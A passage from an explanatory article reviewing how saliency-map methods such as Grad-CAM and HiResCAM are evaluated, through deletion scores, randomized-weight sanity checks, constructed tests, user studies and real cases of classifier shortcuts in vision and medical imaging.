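A breast MRI study from September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, also found that the results depend on what fills the removed areas. Its classifier, a vision transformer, sorted scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant" with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. The researchers removed patches in the order given by each map and replaced them with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the removed patches out of the transformer's computation, so nothing has to be filled in.

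These are some of the deletion scores (lower is better). Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention across layers with gradients for the class, and Grad-SAM weights attention maps by the same kind of gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
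| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first with black patches, Grad-CAM ranked first with white and minimum-intensity patches, and the two tied with attention masking. These changes at the top are small, and the confidence intervals overlap. More importantly, with black patches, every method did about as well as random removal. All the scores were close to 1/3, the average confidence of a three-class classifier with no information, so the black patches probably disabled the classifier wherever they fell. With attention masking, the same maps did clearly better than random removal.

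Part of a method's score also came from being given the class to explain. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random removal.

In the same study, most of the class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, yet their deletion scores differed substantially. A radiologist who checked only whether the bright area covered the lesion would have had little reason to prefer one method to another.

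## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier used on an ordinary photograph or scan, so there is no correct map to compare a saliency map with. Researchers therefore build cases in which they know part of the answer. If they replace a network's weights with random numbers, its maps should change. If they prevent a network from using the bottom of the image, its maps should be blank there. They can also design the images themselves to control which parts reveal the class.

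### Networks with scrambled weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness without using a classifier, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether common saliency methods depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer to the first layer, and made a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact.

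Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed at any stage, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from guided backpropagation. For an X-ray of a child's bones, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and the same network with completely random weights. Plain pixel gradients did change.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, such as integrated gradients, produced maps whose rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline of a bird, however, stayed visible after several more steps of randomization. Multiplying by the pixel values leaves the image visible even when the gradient is noise, so a person judging by eye could mistake a randomized network's map for that of a trained one.

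A network can respond to edges without having learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single convolutional layer whose ReLU outputs are summed. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The same ones are active across a plain patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it.

Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but their results are less clear. On SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, possibly because scrambling the output layer changes the weights of the feature maps but not the feature maps themselves, many of which are active on the object anyway. SSIM may also be a poor measure for smooth blobs. Adebayo and colleagues checked that SSIM is close to zero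 for random noise, but they report no such check for unrelated smooth maps.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks that had memorised over 95% of their shuffled training labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, while guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

Neither test included Grad-CAM++ or a masking model, though Phang and colleagues later ran both tests on their own masking models. Adebayo and colleagues plot the results of scrambling for Fong and Vedaldi's mask search in an appendix, but draw no conclusion from them.

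Later papers disagree about how much the scrambling test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly supports the test, finding that all the methods that leave the backward pass unaltered were sensitive to scrambling. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed this version of the test.

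A likely explanation is that a photograph of a single bird contains little else for any method to mark. Guided backpropagation may still depend on what a network has learned to detect but not on the class being explained, which would be consistent with its nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog".

Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new type of transformer and takes the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a method that drew fresh random noise for every network would also produce low similarity.

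### A wall inside the network

A Grad-CAM map can depend on the weights and still highlight places that don't affect the network's score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this to the averaging of gradients over positions. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, whose values are 2 and 3. The final layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, so the score is 2, all from the first cell.

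| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient of the score | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a weight of 0.5 and applies it to both cells, so the cell that has no effect on the network's output comes out brighter. Grad-CAM++ computes a weight of 1/7, ignoring a factor shared by all feature maps. This weight also multiplies both cells, so the rescaled map is the same as Grad-CAM's.

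HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and adds up the results over the feature maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the score is

$$S^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{kc}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

and the gradient at each cell is the weight $w^{kc}_{ij}$. HiResCAM then adds up the same products as the network does, and the cells of its map sum to the score, apart from the constant $b^c$. Draelos and Carin can't extend this proof to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In networks with global average pooling, such as the standard ResNets, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM.

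To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM where they differ, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's exact maps for all 20 classes but located the objects better. With the best threshold for each class, Grad-CAM's mean IoU on the ResNet was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Online workers who compared the maps side by side also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger and more focused on the object for most classes, so anyone choosing by eye would probably have picked the less faithful method.

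Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this fault directly in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built a network much like VGG-16, with 14 × 14 cells in its last feature maps. In the first fully connected layer, they held every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. The cells above those rows draw on pixels some way below their own position, so the part of the image that cannot affect the output is the bottom 54 of 224 rows of pixels, or 24%, rather than nine fourteenths. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 90.4% without this restriction.

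They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind part. For one set, they joined strips of two photographs. For the other, they had an image generator draw two animals stacked on top of each other. They measured a map's activity in the blind part as

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{blind}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert L \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared map values. The correct result is 0. A map with the same value everywhere would get 49 on the scale below, which multiplies $\mu$ by 100.

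| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM on both sets. This is probably because its weights can't be negative, so every feature map that responds to the lower animal adds brightness there, whereas in Grad-CAM some feature maps cancel others. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. Ablation-CAM instead weights each feature map by how far the score falls when that map is removed. Both methods also fail, because they still use one weight for each whole feature map.

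Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. If $V$ is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \geq \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\, \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert_2$$

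where $m$ is the patch of the image that the cell responds to, $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the grid before and after pooling. The bound depends on what the patch contains and not on which side of the wall it lies. On average, then, Grad-CAM marks any patch that isn't black.

Results vary a good deal around the average. In these random networks, a cell's value before the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, so Grad-CAM leaves any given cell dark about half the time. The theorem also does not cover trained networks, which is why the experiment matters more.

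HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image is unable to affect the network's output. The map correctly shows which cells the network uses, but once enlarged it can be wrong about which pixels the network uses. The animal's legs, for instance, could affect the output through cells above the wall and still be dark in the map.

### Grids of photographs

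Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested maps on whole photographs kept separate in 2 × 2 grids. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and measured the share of a map's positive total that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A perfect map scores 1, and an evenly spread one scores 0.25.

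In the ordinary version of this test, the right answer is not fully known, because if two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed. Rao and colleagues therefore added a version in which the network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own outputs, so that no photograph can affect another's score. They put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A correct map for the top left output leaves the bottom right photograph dark, even though both photographs show the same class.

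They tested VGG11 and ResNet-18, with these results:

| Methods | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients | poor at the level of pixels, good for some methods at the last layer | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM | good at the last layer | marked both copies of the class |
| LayerCAM | good at the last layer | did not mark the second copy |
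| Occlusion | better at later layers | good |
| RISE | poor | poor |

The test's design explains the nearly perfect scores. A photograph that can't affect the class score has a gradient of zero, and covering it doesn't change that score. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test, though it failed the scrambling test, while Grad-CAM does the opposite. Depending on the weights and leaving unused parts of the image blank are separate properties, and a method can have either one without the other.

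RISE is also a perturbation method, but it averages over random masks, so it assigns some importance to a disconnected photograph whenever a mask shows it together with the relevant one. The score probably exaggerates this fault, because RISE gives positive values even to irrelevant areas, such as the water in the two-seal example, and the score penalizes those values too.

The ordinary grid also shows how much the choice of layer matters. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few steps of a network, while pixel gradients explain all of them. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the last convolutional layer, the method located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, pixel-level integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM once the maps were blurred.

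### Birds with removable parts

Walls and grids show which places cannot matter, but not how much the other places do. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured this in *FunnyBirds* with 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render any picture again without, say, the beak, and measure how far the class score falls. They had trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image.

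They score a map by adding up its values over each part and comparing the resulting ranking of the five parts with their ranking by drop in score. They also check whether the map highlights enough parts to identify the species, leaves out irrelevant ones, and changes with the class. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the overall score out of 1 and the second is the rank correlation for the five parts, calculated from the published scores.

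| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.30 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.58 |

Neither family of methods is consistently better. RISE, the perturbation method, ranks the parts best for the transformer but has the lowest overall score on both convolutional networks. Hesse and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++ or a masking model.

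Grad-CAM's correlation on ResNet-50 is only 0.10, even though in that network it shows exactly how the last feature maps produce the score, apart from its ReLU. It is exact only at the level of coarse cells, which evidently doesn't make the map accurate about a part such as a beak. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE do poorly partly because the parts are small.

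Another of their checks uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should give more weight to the pair that species shares. Guessing would score 0.5. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on VGG-16 and 0.78 on ResNet-50, but its 0.48 on the transformer was no better than chance. Integrated gradients scored above 0.9 on all three networks.

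The correct answer in this dataset is a simplification. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, which assumes, as they acknowledge, that each part contributes separately. If the beak and the tail are interchangeable, like the two seals, removing either one alone barely changes the classifier's score, so a map that marks both looks wrong.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

The bird test checks whether a map finds the evidence people expect, but saliency maps are most valuable when the classifier uses something else. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, the kind to which saliency maps belong. The important condition was that the user did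 not know which artefact to look for.

Under that condition, none of the three kinds was effective, especially when the artefact was something like a blurred background. A blur is hard to identify because a map can mark the background but can't show whether the classifier uses the blur, the colours or the scenery. A person has to infer this, which is much easier with a patch of snow or a white circle on a pair of sunglasses.

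Feature attribution also produced false positives, highlighting artefacts that the models did not use. A bright background in a map is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut, unless the same background is dark in maps from a model that does not use the shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may detect spurious correlations nobody knew about in advance.

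### From built cases to ordinary photographs

These failures don't apply equally to all networks. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlight regions the network ignores because the network treats the cells of one feature map differently, as VGG-16 does. A standard ResNet averages each feature map evenly, so its last layer can't ignore the bottom of the grid. Both copies of an animal in the disconnected photographs likewise add to an ordinary ResNet's score, so a map that marks both is correct. The results therefore apply directly to Grad-CAM++ on VGG-type networks, but on a ResNet they mainly concern earlier layers.

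Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence of how a method will perform elsewhere than failing one. Rao and colleagues note that their grids can't test whether a map is right within the relevant photograph, which is all that matters when there is only one photograph. Hesse and colleagues concede that their birds don't fully represent natural images, and recommend adding tests on real photographs. A pass also applies only to the network as tested, because a developer can alter a model so that its maps change but its predictions barely do. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work that did this by fine-tuning against Grad-CAM.

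The polar bear classifier poses a harder problem than a wall does. Pixels behind a wall are disconnected from the output, so their gradient is exactly zero and covering them changes nothing. A method can pass that test just by not highlighting them. The bear's pixels are connected to the output, but the classifier relies on the snow instead. Of these tests, only the planted shortcuts reproduce that situation, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps were ineffective there for users who did not already know what to look for.

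## Studies with people: do the maps help anyone understand the classifier?

Finding a classifier's shortcut with a saliency map depends on the person as well as the map, so some researchers test maps on people. Some ask people which map they prefer or how much they trust the classifier. Others set a task with a right answer, such as spotting a wrong prediction. The Grad-CAM++ paper asked people which map they preferred and treated their answers as evidence of trust.

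### Choosing the better-looking map

Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 250 ImageNet photographs to 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning. Each photograph came with one map from Grad-CAM and one from Grad-CAM++. The participants knew the class of the image but not which method had made which map. They chose the map that better described the object, or answered "same". Each image was worth one point, split in proportion to the 13 answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. People chose Grad-CAM++ in 44% of all answers, and in about two thirds of those that expressed a preference.

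Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this strong evidence that Grad-CAM++ maps make people trust the classifier more. But the question they describe is about the object and doesn't mention the classifier. People can answer it by comparing each map with the animal they see in the photograph, so the study tests how well the maps locate the animal, as judged by eye. This favours Grad-CAM++, because its fuller maps show more of the animal's outline.

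The photographs also came from the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best, all with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.94. The classifier is nearly always right on these classes, so the study can't show whether people would trust it less when it was less reliable.

Researchers still collect judgements of this kind. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a class such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven maps, including ones from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The ranking was meant to measure how well the maps match human attention, and it does this reasonably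 well, but neither study tests whether people have understood the classifier.

### Grad-CAM's own studies

Selvaraju and colleagues had set tasks with right answers a year earlier. They took photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which kind it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so the guided backpropagation maps did not help them identify the object.

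*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used much the same design with 200 participants, who looked at heatmaps for images with at least two objects and said which class the model was focusing on. The task tests whether people can tell the maps for different classes apart, but not whether the maps are faithful, because a hand-drawn box around the right object would get a perfect score.

In their other study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers one map from VGG-16 and one from AlexNet and asked which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

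This is better evidence about trust than the Grad-CAM++ study, because one network did deserve more trust. But VGG-16 was the right answer every time, so workers who just liked its maps better would have scored as well. Guided backpropagation's score of 1.00 makes this plausible, because its maps depend little on the class or the network's weights. The study also used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it didn't test whether a map helps anyone catch a mistake.

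### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps help people judge a classifier's labels. They showed 320 lay users an image, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some users saw nothing more. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw a heatmap from an unrelated network trained to mark the most conspicuous object in any picture. This group is an important control because it shows how much of any benefit comes merely from having the object pointed out.

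The test images were divided equally between correctly classified photographs, misclassified ones, and adversarial images made to fool the classifier. These are the users' average scores, in per cent:

| Shown with the image, label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
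| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation maps or similar images than with confidence scores alone. They also did about one point worse with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant.

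The maps look more useful when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the adversarial images and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. A rule that accepted every ImageNet label above a fixed confidence, with no person involved, was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.77% of the time. But people shown the unrelated heatmap were also among those who beat the classifier by roughly six to eight points, so much of the gain doesn't depend on explaining the classifier. On natural dog photographs, people who saw confidence scores, with or without heatmaps, did worse than the classifier alone (76.45% against 81.14%).

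On the adversarial dog images, showing people a map or similar images tended to make them accept the classifier's wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the heatmaps often highlight a broad part of the dog's body without isolating a feature that identifies the breed. Such a highlight doesn't distinguish one breed from another, but someone who doesn't know the breeds may take it as confirmation of the label.

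They also checked whether users make better decisions when the maps locate the object more accurately. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's IoU and users' accuracy was 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations between users' accuracy and three localisation scores lay between −0.12 and 0.07. These figures cover only correctly classified images, so they don't measure how localisation affects error detection.

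Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 participants each on four kinds of visual explanation, one of them Grad-CAM. They hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its map and judged whether it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw maps for four possible classes and picked the correct class, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The last row comes from a further question, in which they picked the class that the classifier had predicted. These are the results for Grad-CAM, in per cent:

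| Task | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the class the classifier had predicted | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, and for the bird images they believed them almost as often as the right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one has been told. They did not include a group without maps, reasoning that it would have had no relevant information once the class names were hidden. The comparison with chance shows that the maps did little to expose errors, but not that they caused people to believe the predictions, since people might lean towards answering "correct"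 anyway.

The bottom two rows show that Grad-CAM maps gave people some idea of what the classifier had decided, but no idea whether it was right. When the classifier was wrong about a bird, people identified the classifier's choice about half the time, twice the rate of guessing, but did no better than chance at identifying the correct species.

Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, a classifier without explanations had to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores.

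### Learning to predict the classifier

A person can understand a classifier without knowing the right answer for an image, for instance if they know that it calls any dog in the snow a wolf. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of understanding with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Most groups saw maps while studying, but nobody saw maps for the new images, so they had to apply a rule they had learned. A control group studied maps made without the classifier, which showed whatever stood out visually in the image.

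Each score below is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied without maps, averaged over the rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
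| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The first classifier had learned to use the background, like the one Ribeiro and his co-authors built. After five examples, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its outputs correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. This is the best evidence in these studies that a saliency map can teach people about a shortcut. However, this shortcut was easy to name, unlike the blurred backgrounds that users failed to identify in the planted-shortcut experiments.

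In the leaf test, people had to notice veins or edges, and the detailed gradient maps helped most. Grad-CAM's gain was not significant. In the fox test, no method made a significant difference. The researchers chose the fox images so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which made this test the closest to finding out why an ordinary classifier fails.

Colin and colleagues found that how different the marked regions of the two classes looked predicted which maps would help, while deletion scores did not. A map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map marks snow in one picture and grass in another, the viewer can guess the rule, but if it marks a fox's face in both, the viewer does not learn which feature of the face matters. This explanation fits the results well, but it rests on three pairs of classes.

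Faithfulness is hard to study by comparing methods because they also differ in sharpness and complexity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled faithfulness directly by inventing the classifier and its heatmaps. The 200 participants predicted how this simulated AI would label curves, with 20 practice trials and 20 test trials. The highlighted part of the curve overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no less accurate at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

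Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for studies based on ratings, because nobody knows whether a real classifier's map is correct. However, curves are less familiar than photographs, so people may need less help with images.

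### Do the task, the training and the interface decide the outcome?

Defenders of saliency maps can blame poor results on the wrong task, too little training or a confusing display. There is good evidence that the task matters. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found benefits, but also many cases of no effect and some of harm. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little influence. Maps helped more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, than in tasks about the image, such as naming what it shows. In tasks about the AI, the maps usually helped when its prediction was wrong, while in tasks about the image they usually helped when its prediction was correct. One plausible reason is that people checking the AI can take a strange map as a sign of error, but people searching the image are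 led to look in the wrong place.

The strongest evidence for the maps comes from experts at work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to find faulty circuit boards and radiologists to find lung lesions on X-rays. Everyone passed a tutorial and received the AI's score for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

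These are real gains, measured against the same AI without heatmaps. But a worker with about ten seconds for each circuit board mostly needs to know where to look. The factory heatmaps marked places that differed from a faultless product, so the worker could check there for a missing component without understanding the classifier. The experiments also lacked a control heatmap made without the AI, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps helped by explaining the AI's decision, by pointing to a location, or by making people look more closely. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study of deceptive texts and found that even highlighting words at random reliably improved people's accuracy.

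There is less evidence on the effects of training and interface. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts too finely and for hiding numbers that the classifier uses, but this criticism concerns explanations made of example image patches, not Grad-CAM. When Kim and colleagues changed their display to show the class names, accuracy fell slightly. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, expertise didn't obviously help either. Five machine learning researchers using Grad-CAM scored 68.00% on ImageNet, and six using similar training images scored 76.67%, but these groups are too small to be conclusive.

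A better tutorial could teach people that a bright patch on the object doesn't mean the label is right, which might reduce the false confidence seen with the dogs and birds. People still couldn't learn which feature of a fox's face the classifier uses, because the map doesn't contain that information.

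## Use on real classifiers: shortcuts found, and maps in medicine

The people in those studies could look at a map but couldn't experiment on the classifier. Researchers who suspect a shortcut in their own classifier can edit its images or change its training data and see what happens. For several shortcuts traced with saliency maps, the evidence comes at least as much from such experiments as from the maps.

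### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on test images. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face and hair, and it labelled several female doctors "nurse" and several male nurses "doctor". Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images from the search and women in 93% of the nurse images, so calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right about 85% of the time on those images.

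The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the new maps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

A bright patch over a face doesn't show whether the network uses gender, age or expression. The pattern of errors and the count of men and women pointed to gender. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the second test set as "more balanced", so the 82% and 90% figures may come from different images and be less comparable than they look. Hiding the faces from the original network would have been a more direct test.

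*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) uses Grad-CAM maps to measure bias. It counts a map as biased if it highlights the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear, then calculates the share of predictions with biased maps that are wrong. In one set of results, the maps for male nurses highlighted these features when the classifier was wrong and justified ones when it was right. The paper compares its scores with the difference in accuracy between men and women, which anyone with gender labels can compute without a map.

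### A copyright tag that meant "horse"

The clearest case of a shortcut involves an older kind of model, the Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the edge patterns in small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a neural network. On the horse class of PASCAL VOC 2007, the two had almost the same average precision, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

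Lapuschkin and colleagues made maps for both the network and the Fisher vector classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation, whose pixel values add up to the class score. The network's maps marked the horse and rider. For some images, the Fisher vector maps marked the bottom left corner, where the photograph carried a copyright tag. About a fifth of the dataset's horse images had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

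The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. Removing the tag left the network's output virtually unchanged, so the edit itself hadn't damaged the picture. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

They don't show how often the classifier relied on the tag. Four fifths of the horse images had no tag, and one map describes one image. To cover the whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a map for every image of a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For "horse", SpRAy found four:

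- a horse with a rider
- a tag in an upright picture
- a tag in a wide picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. Pictures of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the padded strip as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already checked maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this, although the strip lay well away from any aeroplane.

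Evidence outside the object can also come from its usual surroundings rather than an artefact of this kind. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the average positive relevance of pixels outside the annotated boxes with the average inside. For the network, the ratio of outside to inside was relatively high for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together, so a table helps to identify a chair. The Fisher vector classifier relied on water to recognise boats. An unedited picture of a shipwreck on dry land tested this reliance, and the classifier labelled it "aeroplane".

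### Hospitals in chest X-rays

In medicine, a shortcut can come from where a scan was made. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

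AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. Much of the classifier's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital.

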